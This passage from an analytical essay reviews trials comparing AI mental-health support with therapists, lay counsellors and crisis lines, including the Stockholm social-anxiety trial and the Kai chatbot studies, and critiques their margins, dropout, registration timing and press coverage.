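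The trial had little chance of passing. The team planned for 480 people but stopped at 263, and many final scores were missing. As a result, the standard error of the difference was 2.41 points, and the margin was only 1.38 standard errors wide. If AI feedback were exactly as good as the therapists', a trial would need a margin of 2.80 standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing, and this one had only about a 28% chance. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that AI feedback is worse. The team's Bayesian analysis gave a 79% probability that the true difference was within the margin in either direction, 17% that AI was worse by more than the margin, and 4% that it was better by more than the margin.

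### What the other groups change

If the trial had included only the people with AI feedback, readers would have seen a fall of nearly 12 points and concluded that AI feedback works very well.

Adding the waitlist seems to confirm this. People in the five treated groups ended up 13.64 points less anxious than people on the waitlist, an effect size of 1.23, compared with an average of 0.95 for depression therapy against waitlists. Dropout may explain some of that difference. About 86% of the waitlist gave a final score, compared with 53% of the treated groups, and if the people who benefited least were the likeliest to leave, the treatment looks better than it was. This waitlist also improved unusually little, whereas the one in *Anna vs. Judith* improved by 6.63 points on the same scale in only four weeks.

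The trial was designed to compare AI feedback with the feedback given to the human feedback groups, and AI feedback looked nearly as good as a therapist's.

A self-help group got the same programme with no feedback, and its members did about as well as everyone else. In the team's analysis, people with feedback ended up 0.96 points more anxious than people without it, with an interval from 4.69 points less anxious to 6.60 points more. So the trial found no sign that feedback helped, whether an AI or a human wrote it. AI and human feedback most likely gave similar results because the programme itself produced most of the improvement.

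This leaves it unclear whether the trial could have distinguished effective feedback from ineffective feedback (its assay sensitivity). If feedback adds nothing, then AI feedback, human feedback and no feedback are all equally good, and matching a therapist is no achievement. A health service that accepted the result would stop sending messages rather than replace its therapists' messages with an AI's.

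It probably shouldn't do that on this evidence. Only 20 people in the self-help group gave a final score, so their average could easily be off by several points. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which human guidance worked slightly better than automated guidance, both for symptoms and for keeping people in treatment. In their own trial, 55% of the people with feedback gave final scores, compared with 45% in the self-help group. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if a weekly message helps people continue.

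### Losing two-thirds of the benefit

The margin would have been too generous even if the trial had been large enough. In the trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the team expected guided patients to do better than self-help patients by an effect size of 0.46 because of the feedback. Everyone in the feedback groups got the same programme, so if an AI wrote worse feedback than a therapist, it could reduce the benefit by at most 0.46.

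- Expected benefit of feedback: 0.46
- Loss that the margin allows: 0.30
- Benefit that must remain: 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16

An AI's feedback could provide 65% less benefit than a therapist's and still count as "not worse". The remaining benefit of 0.16 would be less than two points on the SPIN.

The margin of 0.30 is only a quarter of the 1.23 by which the programme beat waiting, but defending it on that basis gives the AI credit for the reading and exercises, which it didn't supply. By the same logic, an AI that sent every patient a blank message would keep most of the treatment's benefit.

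Keeping half of the benefit, as the FDA usually requires of new heart drugs, would set the margin at 0.23, or 2.5 points. By the simple formula in the previous section, a trial would then need final scores from about 300 people per group, though weekly measurements can reduce that number. A cautious researcher would set a smaller margin, because 0.46 is an expected average rather than the lower end of an interval. The Stockholm result can't support any margin, because its interval for the benefit of feedback includes zero. Even the upper end of that interval, 4.69 points or 0.42, is just below the 0.46 that the team had planned for.

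The paper calls the margin pre-specified, but ISRCTN registered the trial on 9 April 2026, about seven months after recruitment began and in the month it ended. The team may well have chosen 0.30 much earlier, since the ethics authority approved the study in March 2025, but nobody can confirm that from the public record.

### Did it matter what patients believed?

Before the trial, the researchers asked people to imagine getting feedback from a human and from an AI, and to rate how credible each treatment seemed. The human version scored 35.0 on average and the AI version 30.0, and 74% rated the human version higher. If low expectations make a treatment less effective, an AI could do worse than a therapist even if both sent identical messages.

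The trial found no sign of this. People told that an AI wrote their feedback ended up 0.73 points less anxious than people told that a human did, with an interval of about five points either way. Both groups reported about equally strong relationships with whoever was writing to them.

But many patients didn't believe what they were told. At the end, they rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human):

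| Who wrote it | Told human | Told AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3 | 30.4 |
| AI | 34.8 | 22.3 |

People who got AI feedback and were told it was human still leaned towards thinking it came from AI. Even people who had a human therapist, and knew what they'd been told, were close to undecided. The trial's advertisements had mentioned AI, which probably made everyone suspicious and may have put off the people who would mind it most. The trial was therefore a weak test of whether patients' beliefs about the source of feedback matter. It does show that patients' prior doubts about AI didn't noticeably worsen their results.

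### A headline and a paper

Stockholm University's press release, *AI or human?* (2026), states in its headline that social anxiety "improved almost equally regardless of who provided the support". That is a defensible description of the averages, but it goes too far as a conclusion because the interval includes the possibility that AI feedback is worse by 5.91 points, about two-fifths of the improvement among people who received human feedback.

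The release mentions a group that received no feedback but omits its results. A reader would naturally assume that AI and human support both helped, and about equally. With that result included, the headline could just as well have been that social anxiety improved almost equally with or without support.

The researchers are more careful than the headline. In the release, Carlbring, who led the study, says that they have not shown that AI can replace psychologists and that they plan a larger trial to test for equivalence. The paper says that non-inferiority was not established and that the self-help result leaves the main comparison in doubt. Its abstract is less cautious, and ends by suggesting that expectations rather than outcomes may be the barrier to AI-supported therapy. That would follow only if the outcomes were known to be similar. The paper also discloses that Carlbring has received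 fees within the past three years from OpenAI, whose models wrote the AI feedback.

### Kai against group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial from Israel, randomised 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of the AI agent Kai, group therapy or a waitlist. Kai reduced anxiety on the 21-point GAD-7 by 2.17 points more than group therapy did (95% interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than the waitlist did (1.65 to 2.65).

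Those two numbers are almost the same, so group therapy and waiting must have had almost the same result. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, confirms that the two did not differ significantly on anxiety. The companion paper by Shoshani and colleagues, which supplied the depression scores in the first section, gives the averages for 977 students:

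| Anxiety (GAD-7) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

Students in group therapy became more anxious, by the same amount as students who received no treatment. That increase accounts for more than half of Kai's advantage over group therapy, and Kai users' anxiety scores fell by less than a point.

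"Better than therapy" therefore means only that Kai did better than a group therapy that had no visible effect on these students' anxiety. The comparison with group therapy adds almost nothing to the comparison with the waitlist, since the therapy group was in effect a second waitlist on this measure. HCPLive's headline, *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, is even odder, because the waitlist, not Kai, matched group therapy on this measure.

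None of this undermines the finding that Kai beat the waitlist, which doesn't depend on whether the group therapy worked.

The group therapy may have done so little because each student got little individual time. Students met weekly for 90 minutes, in groups of about 20, with a licensed clinical psychologist. If everyone spoke equally and the psychologist said nothing, each student would get four and a half minutes. Kai users spent 82 minutes a week, all of it on their own problems. Poor attendance doesn't explain the result, since students came to 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average. The psychologists also covered more than 90% of the planned material. The researchers point out that the two treatments differed in dose, availability and personal tailoring, so the result can't show that Kai's therapeutic content was better.

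Shoshani gave HCPLive another explanation. The trial took place during a long period of stress in Israel, and a weekly group may not have been enough for students whose anxiety flared up at midnight. She said she would not frame the result as AI being "better than therapy". Her explanation is plausible and fits the rise in anxiety in both comparison groups. If it is right, Kai's advantage might shrink in calmer times, when anxious students tend to improve on their own or a weekly session helps more.

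Group therapy did beat the waitlist on depression in the companion paper, by 1.25 points on the PHQ-9 (0.61 to 1.90), and it also improved well-being. So for depression, unlike anxiety, the trial can compare Kai with a treatment that worked.

Kai outperformed group therapy by 0.65 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.30. The whole interval favors Kai, so Kai would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin. Even with a 99% interval, Kai could be worse by only about 0.2 points, or 0.04 standard deviations, which is within even Rief and Hofmann's margin of 0.05. This is the strongest evidence from either trial that an AI can relieve symptoms as well as clinicians can, though the researchers hadn't planned the trial as a non-inferiority test.

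However, the clinicians beat the waitlist by only 1.25 points, an effect size of about 0.23, while psychotherapy for depression usually beats waitlists by about 0.7 or more. The students' mild symptoms may have limited what therapy could do for them in any format. But each psychologist treated 20 students at once, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot can match the same psychologist in individual therapy.

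### Would anyone notice the difference?

Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that the improvement was numerical and that it wasn't clear whether people felt less depressed or anxious. The average improvement of 0.91 points on a 21-point scale supports his doubt.

The share of students who crossed the clinical cut-off gives a different impression. In the companion paper, 56.5% of the Kai users who began with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more scored below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waitlist. These differences are large, and they concern the students who most needed help. But someone who goes from 10 to 9 counts as much as someone who goes from 18 to 3, so the percentages exaggerate how much changed. The waitlist's 7.3% is also strangely low, since regression to the mean alone should have brought more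 people below the cut-off. Perhaps the stress of that period kept scores high, but it means that Kai was compared with a group that improved unusually little.

Kai reduced anxiety by an estimated 2.92 points in lonelier students and 1.14 points in less lonely ones. The loneliest students spent 124 minutes a week on the platform, compared with 61 for the least lonely. Group therapy also reduced anxiety more in lonely students, so they may respond more to any kind of company.

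Three months after the treatment ended, Kai users were still 1.58 points less anxious than the therapy group (0.80 to 2.36), although only 64% of the students answered the follow-up survey. Dolan reports that Kai users also became less likely to say they planned to seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted. This could be good if the students felt better and no longer needed a therapist, but a student with mild relief and a serious problem might put off seeing one.

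### One trial, and the company behind it

The two Kai papers almost certainly describe the same students. Both report a three-group trial of Kai among students in Israel in 2025, with a mean age of 23.1 and nearly identical results. The companion paper cites the registration number for ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), and that entry lists the other paper as the trial's results and gives 995 as the number enrolled. Any count of the evidence on AI against clinicians, including a meta-analysis, should treat the papers as one study so that the trial doesn't get twice the weight it deserves.

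The lead researcher also has a stake in the product. Shoshani is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes Kai, according to both HCPLive and Dolan. The registration describes the study as self-funded, and the companion paper states that an assistant with no ties to the company handled the randomisation. These safeguards help, but they don't protect against subtler influences, such as the choice of a 20-person group as the comparison for Kai. Students also knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms, so enthusiasm for the product could have affected their answers.

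The companion paper calls the trial pre-registered, but data collection began on 10 April 2025 and ISRCTN registered the trial on 12 May. The registration also names substance use as a main outcome, with a prediction that Kai would reduce it, but neither paper includes it among the main outcomes.

A second experiment in the registration compares Kai with individual counselling at the university's counselling service, which is much closer to what most people mean by seeing a therapist. Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), the study protocol, plans for 164 students in three groups and states that the researchers expect Kai to produce "equal or superior results to traditional therapy", but it sets no non-inferiority margin. The registry entry, last edited in April 2026, lists no result for this experiment.

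The result probably won't settle much when it appears, because the trial has only about 55 students per group. At that size, an equally good chatbot has an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test only if the margin is at least 2.80 × √(2/55), or about 0.53 standard deviations. A shortfall that large would cancel most of the benefit psychotherapy has over a waitlist.

### Rating replies instead of tracking patients

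When researchers compare what AI and therapists write, the results depend heavily on who the therapists were and how much time they had.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public website where people posted problems and licensed therapists answered them. They put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama with no special instructions, as an ordinary user would. 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated both sets of answers without being told that any came from an AI. Both groups found the AI answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the ones from Counsel Chat.

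The therapists whose answers lost were writing short public posts to strangers. They couldn't ask questions back, which is most of what a therapist does in a first meeting, and they had no reason to polish their posts for judges. The AI answers were also longer, and readers may mistake length for care. So the study shows that general-purpose assistants write better message-board answers than therapists do. That comparison is fair for someone choosing between posting on such a site and asking ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence about therapy.

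Although the raters preferred the AI's answers, 74% said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support. The therapists were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information, often because they worried about wrong or harmful content. The study couldn't test that worry because the researchers had checked every answer beforehand to make sure none was harmful.

A Danish experiment gave the human writers better conditions. For *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) invented messages from patients in an online CBT programme for functional somatic disorder, which causes lasting physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Four psychologists who had worked in the programme wrote the human replies, with up to 30 minutes for each, and took 18 on average. The AI replies came from Llama 3.1 70B, an open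 model from 2024 that the team ran on its own hardware to keep patient data private. The researchers always used the model's first answer. The psychologists and the AI got the same summary of the treatment and the same target length.

Fifty-four psychologists and doctors with relevant experience then rated five pairs of replies from 1 to 5:

| Quality | AI | Therapists | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
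| Overall | 4.00 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 | 0.13, favouring therapists |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 | 0.24 |
| Fit with the treatment | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0.03 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 | 0.42 |

The AI's large lead from the message-board study disappeared on every measure except empathy. That may be because these therapists knew the programme, had time, and wrote at about the same length as the AI. It may also be because specialists are harder to impress, or because the model, Llama 3.1, was weak. It was already far behind the leading models when the clinicians rated its replies in late 2025, so a current assistant might do better.

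The 54 judges scored only ten replies, and at most four therapists wrote the human ones. Adding judges makes the scores for those replies more precise, but it can't show whether other therapists would have written better or worse ones. Five messages is also a small sample of what patients write.

### Can people tell who wrote the reply?

If judges can spot the AI, their opinion of AI can affect their scores. In the message-board study, neither the public nor the therapists were good at this. The Danish clinicians did better, correctly identifying 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI replies, where guessing would give 50%. The human replies had been translated from Danish with their quirks and errors left in, which probably helped the clinicians recognize some of them.

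It's unclear which side this helps. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated human replies higher once they learned who had written them, while their ratings of AI replies barely changed. If the Danish clinicians reacted the same way, recognising a colleague's writing would have raised the therapists' scores, so a perfectly blind comparison would have favoured the AI slightly more.

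Blind ratings also reflect a situation that users are rarely in, since someone who writes to ChatGPT knows it is an AI. For that person, the ratings that matter are those from people who know the source.

### Whole sessions and scales made for therapists

A single reply shows very little of what a therapist does, so some researchers have experts judge longer conversations. Hlynsson and colleagues cite one such study of an AI delivering behavioural activation, a treatment that gets depressed people doing rewarding things again. Experts rated the AI as equal to or better than human trainees. Trainees are a sensible comparison if the AI might do a trainee's job, but they are a lower standard than experienced therapists.

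CBT trainers judge sessions with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. An expert listens to a recording and scores the therapist from 0 to 6 on each of 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, understanding the patient and assigning homework. A common pass mark is 40 out of 66. AI sessions could be scored the same way, but a passing score may not be enough to call an AI competent.

The pass mark was set for humans. A trainee who can run a well-structured session has usually also learned to remember last week's conversation, notice when a patient has gone quiet, and recognise an emergency. Because these abilities tend to come together in humans, the scale doesn't need to test them all. But an AI can set a perfect agenda every time and still miss something a trainee would catch. A high score would show that the AI does the 11 things on the scale well, but its other abilities would need separate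 tests.

Even among human therapists, following a method closely didn't predict how well patients did in the meta-analysis that Leichsenring's team cited.

### Why a better reply may not mean a better recovery

The Danish clinicians' comments suggest one reason. They described the AI's replies as polished but generic, sometimes too empathetic, and not challenging enough. Treatment for anxiety often has to be uncomfortable, because people get over a fear of speaking up in meetings largely by doing it. In the Stockholm trial, 47% of the people who reported on side effects said they experienced more anxiety, which is common when patients face what they fear, and the treated groups still improved far more than the waitlist. A judge who reads one reply can see whether it is kind, but not whether the patient later spoke up in a meeting.

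Patients can be as impressed as judges. Some people in Stockholm who got AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well and that their therapist had chosen the right profession, Carlbring recalls in Stockholm University's press release. But people in the self-help group, who had no such exchange with anyone, did about as well.

Supporters of rating studies could reply that feeling understood is part of what makes therapy work. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger bond with Kai, which therapists call the alliance, saw their symptoms improve more. The standardised coefficient was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match in a simple comparison of two measures. But according to the registration, the researchers asked about Kai's supportive qualities only at the end of the 12 weeks. By then, students who felt better had good reason to think well of Kai, whatever had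 helped them.

The Stockholm team measured the alliance every week, so they could check whether changes in it came before or after changes in anxiety. People who reported a stronger alliance tended to have lower anxiety in the next few weeks, but the standardised coefficient was only 0.07. Hlynsson and colleagues note that the link would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. On that estimate, even a reply that made patients feel much better understood would barely change their anxiety a few weeks later.

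## How good is an untrained human helper?

A claim that an AI assistant supports people better than an untrained person would is hard to assess without knowing who that person is. A best friend, a stranger on Reddit, a volunteer on a peer-support app and a community health worker with a nine-day course are all lay helpers, because none of them has professional mental health training. Otherwise they have little in common:

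| Helper | Preparation | Who steps in if things go badly | What the helper brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | None | Whoever the friend thinks to call | Years of shared history, and practical help |
| Stranger online | None | Perhaps a moderator | Sometimes experience of the same problem |
| Peer supporter | Some training, which varies widely | Depends on the organisation | Experience of similar problems |
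| Lay counsellor | Days to months of training in one treatment | A supervisor, with a specialist further up | A manual, and often local knowledge |

In trials, lay counsellors have come surprisingly close to professionals. Those trials reveal much less about the friend or the stranger.

### Professors against therapists

In 1979 Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley published the best-known experiment on what professional training adds. Distressed college students, about 15 in each group, had a limited course of therapy with either experienced psychotherapists or college professors. The professors had no clinical training, but the researchers had picked them for their warmth. Strupp and Hadley expected the therapists' technical skills to produce better results, but on average the students who saw professors improved about as much as those who saw therapists.

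In *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*, Stein and Lambert (1984) converted the independent clinicians' ratings from this experiment into an effect size of 0.19 in the therapists' favour. With 15 students per group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 in the professors' favour to 0.9 in the therapists'. The upper end is larger than the 0.70 by which psychotherapy typically beats a waitlist. So the experiment can't show that training is useless, and even a precise finding of no difference would apply only to unusually warm, well-educated listeners.

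In the same year the psychologist Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 studies that compared professionals with "paraprofessionals", meaning students, volunteers and others without graduate training in therapy. Rhodes recounts in *Shoulda. Coulda. Woulda* that the paraprofessionals did better in 12 studies and the professionals in one. Small samples could easily explain why the other 29 studies found no clear difference, but they don't explain why paraprofessionals did better in 12 of the 13 that found one.

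Critics attributed Durlak's findings to poor studies. In 1980, Fisher and Nietzel rejected nearly all the studies on his list, and Stein and Lambert agreed that most were inconclusive or badly flawed. Stein and Lambert also noticed that researchers who already favoured non-traditional helpers tended to get results that supported their view. Bias could explain this, or those researchers may have run better programmes.

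Later reviews mostly found little difference between professionals and paraprofessionals. In 1984 Hattie, Sharpley and Rogers calculated that the average person helped by a paraprofessional finished better off than 63% of those helped by professionals, an effect size of about 0.33. *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?* (Berman and Norton, 1985) dropped the problematic studies, corrected the statistics and found the two groups about equally effective. Professionals did slightly better in brief treatments and with older patients.

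The 46 effect sizes in Stein and Lambert's own analysis, which compared more and less experienced helpers, averaged exactly zero. About half of them were zero, though two groups of patients almost never have identical results. Probably many studies reported only "no significant difference", and the reviewers had to enter a zero. The less experienced helpers averaged 1.4 years of training and practice, and some were graduate students in the field, so this wasn't purely a test of laypeople. Almost none of the studies had an untreated group, and Stein and Lambert themselves called the zeros inconclusive.

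Two later papers make the draw more believable. *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy* concludes that paraprofessionals usually do better than control groups and about as well as professionals, so the draw probably doesn't mean that neither helped. *Another dodo bird verdict?* (1995) re-examined the criticisms and found no sign that the studies' weaknesses had systematically biased the results against professionals. This old literature makes a large professional advantage unlikely for people with mild or moderate problems, but it is too crude to rule out a small one.

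### Lay counsellors in modern trials

Newer trials are much better designed, largely because many countries have had to rely on lay workers. When researchers tested the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe, the country had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people. These four trials give the clearest results:

| Trial | Lay helpers | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench, Zimbabwe | Community health workers, 9 days' training | Enhanced usual care | 13.7% depressed after 6 months, against 49.9% |
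| Healthy Activity Program, India | Lay counsellors, 3-week course and 6-month internship | Enhanced usual care | 64% in remission after 3 months, against 39% |
| SUMMIT, US and Canada | Nurses and midwives without formal mental health training | Psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers | Non-inferior after 3 months |
| Thinking Healthy, Pakistan | Local mothers with an app, 18 hours' training | Community health workers, 5 days' training | 92.3% in remission 3 months after birth, against 83.5% |

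*Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomised 24 clinics in Harare, with 573 patients. The health workers who delivered the intervention were women with an average age of 53 and ten years of schooling. Over six sessions on a bench outside the clinic, each patient named a problem, such as unemployment, and worked out a feasible next step. These patients' scores on a local 14-point symptom scale fell from 10.4 to 3.8. The comparison group received a nurse's assessment, brief counselling and access to medication, and its scores fell only from 10.5 to 8.9.

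That difference is enormous and may not be typical. A 2023 trial of the Friendship Bench randomised 16 health facilities in rural Zimbabwe that treated people with HIV. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* lists no improvement in depression or distress at the trial's 12-month follow-up.

The Indian result is more moderate and has held up for longer. In *The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment*, Patel, Weobong and colleagues (2017) enrolled 495 people whose PHQ-9 scores averaged 17.9, far more depressed than the students who used Kai. Lay counsellors gave the treatment group six to eight sessions of behavioural activation. The effect size was 0.48, compared with 0.32 for psychotherapy against the richer kinds of usual care in Munder's data. *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme* reports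 that the treatment group was still less depressed than the comparison group after a year, though the gap had shrunk from 7.6 to 4.5 points on the depression scale.

Unlike the two trials above, SUMMIT included professional therapists, as *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* describes. It tested behavioural activation for depression during pregnancy and after birth, in person and by video. Its protocol required the specialists to have at least five years of therapy experience. *Bridges to treatment satisfaction* reports that the non-specialists were non-inferior to the specialists on both depression and anxiety.

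Nurses and midwives are used to talking to worried patients, so SUMMIT doesn't closely test how well the average person would do. It also had no untreated group to confirm that the treatment worked. Still, it is a much stronger basis for comparing lay and professional therapists than anything Durlak had.

### Mothers with an app

The Pakistani trial is the closest of the four to the AI question because software delivered part of the therapy. Rahman, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers*, randomised 70 village clusters with 980 depressed pregnant women. In half of the clusters, community health workers delivered an established CBT programme. In the other half, peers, who were local women with no healthcare background, brought a tablet to each home. Animated characters acted out common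 problems and taught the CBT, and the peer paused the story to discuss how it applied to the woman's own life. The characters followed scripts, so this was not a chatbot.

The researchers set the non-inferiority margin at 10 percentage points of remission. In the programme's original trial, 77% of treated women recovered, compared with 47% in usual care, so a loss of 10 points would keep two-thirds of the 30-point benefit. Remission was 8.9 points higher with peers than with health workers, and the lower end of the interval was 4.3 points in the peers' favour, so they would have passed with any margin. By six months after birth, the peers' advantage had narrowed to 2.9 points and was no longer statistically significant, although the interval (−1.3 to 7.1) still excluded a loss of 10 points.

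The health workers were lay helpers themselves, each responsible for about 250 households on top of the counselling, so this result doesn't show that peers with an app match therapists. The peers may have done better because they had more time, because they knew the life these women led, or because the app helped them deliver the CBT as intended. The trial tested the peers and the app together, so it can't show how well either would have done alone.

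### Who stands behind the lay worker

All of these helpers had support from supervisors or peers. In Harare, supervisors trained in mental health took over patients who hadn't improved after six sessions or who had suicidal thoughts, and a psychiatrist assessed anyone whose score had worsened by the third session. In India, counsellors met weekly to rate recordings of one another's sessions. In Pakistan, specialists supervised experienced peers, who supervised the other peers.

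This support probably matters a great deal. Rhodes describes one of Durlak's studies, in which college students tried to help struggling schoolchildren. Unsupervised students achieved nothing, while carefully supervised ones did as well as professionals. Durlak thought the paraprofessionals' success might be due to selection, training, supervision and step-by-step programmes, none of which a kind friend has.

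Most of the trials also excluded the most dangerous cases. The Friendship Bench excluded people with suicidal intent or psychosis. According to *Barriers and Facilitators to Resuming In-Person Psychotherapy with Perinatal Patients*, SUMMIT had similar exclusions and also turned away people with mania or substance dependence. Clinicians are trained to recognise and handle these conditions, so a trial that excludes them leaves out much of what that training is for. Temerty Medicine (2025), the University of Toronto's medical faculty, accordingly says the non-specialists' sessions are not meant to replace specialist therapy.

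It is less clear whether severe depression needs a professional. In Stein and Lambert's review, experienced therapists tended to get better results when patients were more disturbed, but hardly any of the patients had severe, chronic problems. In India, lay counselling helped the most severely depressed patients most, by 12 points on the depression scale compared with 6 for the others. This shows that lay counsellors can help such patients, but a psychiatrist might have helped them more. *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* reports that patients with suicidal thoughts benefited about as much from the Friendship Bench as those without. But suicidal thoughts are much more common than suicidal intent, and the health workers referred these patients upwards.

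Clients may also be more likely to drop out early when they see a lay helper. Stein and Lambert cite a study of over 13,000 clients at 17 US community mental health centres, in which those who never returned after the first session were more likely to have seen a paraprofessional. However, the clients were not randomly assigned to helpers, and studies in college counselling centres did not find this pattern.

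### Which claim is harder to earn?

For moderate depression, requiring an AI assistant to be "better than a layperson" may be almost the same standard as requiring it to be "as good as a clinician", provided that the layperson has a manual and a supervisor.

The Healthy Activity Program's effect of 0.48 was more than twice the 0.21 that the review of 20 generative chatbot trials found for depression. The comparison is rough because the Indian patients started with much worse symptoms. Still, developers have little reason to assume that a chatbot will easily outperform a lay counsellor, though it may more easily outperform a stranger who replies "hang in there".

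An AI that matches a clinician may have shown less skill than it seems. The specialists in SUMMIT delivered a short, fixed treatment to patients without the gravest risks. If a midwife can deliver that treatment as well as a psychologist, then an AI that matches the psychologist at it has only matched the midwife too. It hasn't shown that it can tell grief from depression or notice that a new mother is becoming psychotic, because the psychologists had little chance to show those skills in the trial either.

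These results probably make lay helpers look somewhat better against clinicians than they are, because a fixed treatment stops good clinicians from using their wider skills. This applies equally to a trial that compares an AI with clinicians who must follow a manual, so anyone who discounts the lay-helper results for this reason should discount that trial's results too.

### Peer supporters, experts and AI

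*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) gives reason to doubt that experts would be neutral judges if asked to choose between lay helpers' messages and an AI's.

In one study, 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore chatted by text with a distressed young person played by GPT-4o. The same model also suggested replies to the supporters. Six mental health professionals, mostly counsellors, then each reviewed recordings of two of the chats.

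Several supporters believed they had avoided giving advice, but the professionals saw advice given too early in both short and long chats, often before the supporter had found out what was wrong. They thought supporters in 10 of the conversations demanded too much of the client by sending long messages or asking several questions at once. In one, the client wrote of wanting to "escape from all these", which could hint at suicidal thinking, and the professionals worried about supporters who moved to solutions without exploring such remarks. One supporter's messages were so stilted that a professional wondered whether an AI had written them.

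Some of this is a difference in values. Peer supporters share their own experiences and offer informal reassurance because they aren't trying to be therapists, and several of the professionals accepted that. An AI that has learned counselling technique would do well with judges who look for it, but people who want to hear from somebody who has been through the same thing might prefer a peer supporter. The experts' judgement deserves more weight when a helper misses a hint of suicide, because that isn't a matter of taste.

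The study is small, and only one professional reviewed each chat, so a different reviewer might have been less critical. We can't know whether the early advice did any harm, because the client wasn't real. The client was also implausibly easy to console. One professional doubted that a distressed person would become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes.

The study reports how peers responded to the AI's suggestions, but it doesn't compare the AI with peers. Nine of the 12 peers used its suggestions at least once, usually after rewording them, and one found some better than what she would have written. Others said the suggestions were generic or arrived too late to be useful. The professionals preferred replies in which the supporter had adapted a suggestion rather than copied it whole.

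AI probably writes better single replies than most strangers do. In the study by Wang and colleagues, general-purpose assistants outscored licensed therapists' short public posts, and there is little reason to expect the average forum user to write better posts than those therapists. But a stranger who has recovered from the same illness as the person seeking help can offer proof that recovery happens, which an AI can't.

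### What a fair test against a friend would need

Rating single replies would be especially unfair to friends. A stranger would think "Is it your dad again?" is a poor answer, but it may be exactly right for someone whose father has been drinking. At a minimum, a real friend should write the reply, and the person who receives it should judge it.

Friends give much of their help outside messages. They bring food, drive someone to an appointment, or notice that they have stopped mentioning their course. The lay programmes also provided some help of this kind. Health workers in Harare phoned or visited patients who missed a session, and over 90% of the Indian counsellors' later sessions took place in the patient's home. A fair trial would therefore have to run for months and measure practical help, loneliness and warning signs noticed, as well as symptoms. It should also measure how the friends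 are coping, since an AI could spare them some exhausting nights.

Availability favors the AI. Suppose talking with a friend lowers a woman's distress by 3 points on a ten-point scale, but she can reach the friend only every other night, while an AI lowers it by 2 points whenever she likes. Averaged over all her bad nights, the friend lowers her distress by 1.5 points and the AI by 2. If she calls the friend when she can and uses the AI otherwise, the average is 2.5. If having the AI leads her to stop calling, the average falls back to 2, and she also loses her breakfasts with the friend.

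So the trial should track whether AI users see less of their friends. Because researchers can't assign anyone a best friend, they could ask participants to name one in advance and then randomise them to an AI assistant, a weekly talk with that friend, both, or neither. Friends would probably be more attentive than usual in scheduled talks, so the "neither" group, whose members carry on with their ordinary friendships, would be the better guide to everyday life. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between any two of the four groups would take about 1,600 people in total. People with no friend to name would need a separate trial comparing the AI with no intervention.

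## What would it mean to match a crisis line?

To match a crisis line, an AI assistant would have to do as much good as the line does, and nobody knows how much that is. Observers have listened in on thousands of calls, and many callers seem calmer by the end, but researchers have hardly ever used a control group. The comparison is also complicated because most assistants respond to a crisis by giving the line's number, so the line is part of what the AI offers.

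### What happens on a call

Crisis lines are free and mostly anonymous services that people in acute distress can phone, text or message. Practice differs between lines, but a full contact goes roughly like this:

| Step | What the crisis worker does | What a general-purpose assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Answers and listens | Answer within seconds, at any hour |
| Risk assessment | Asks about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent and past attempts | Ask the same questions |
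| De-escalation | Stays with the caller until the worst has passed | Do much of this in conversation |
| Safety plan | Works out with the caller what to do if the crisis returns | Help write the plan, but not check that anyone acts on it |
| Follow-up | Refers the caller to care, and on some lines calls back | Suggest care, but usually not get in touch first |
| Emergency | Sends help if the danger is immediate | Urge the person to call for help, but usually not send anyone |

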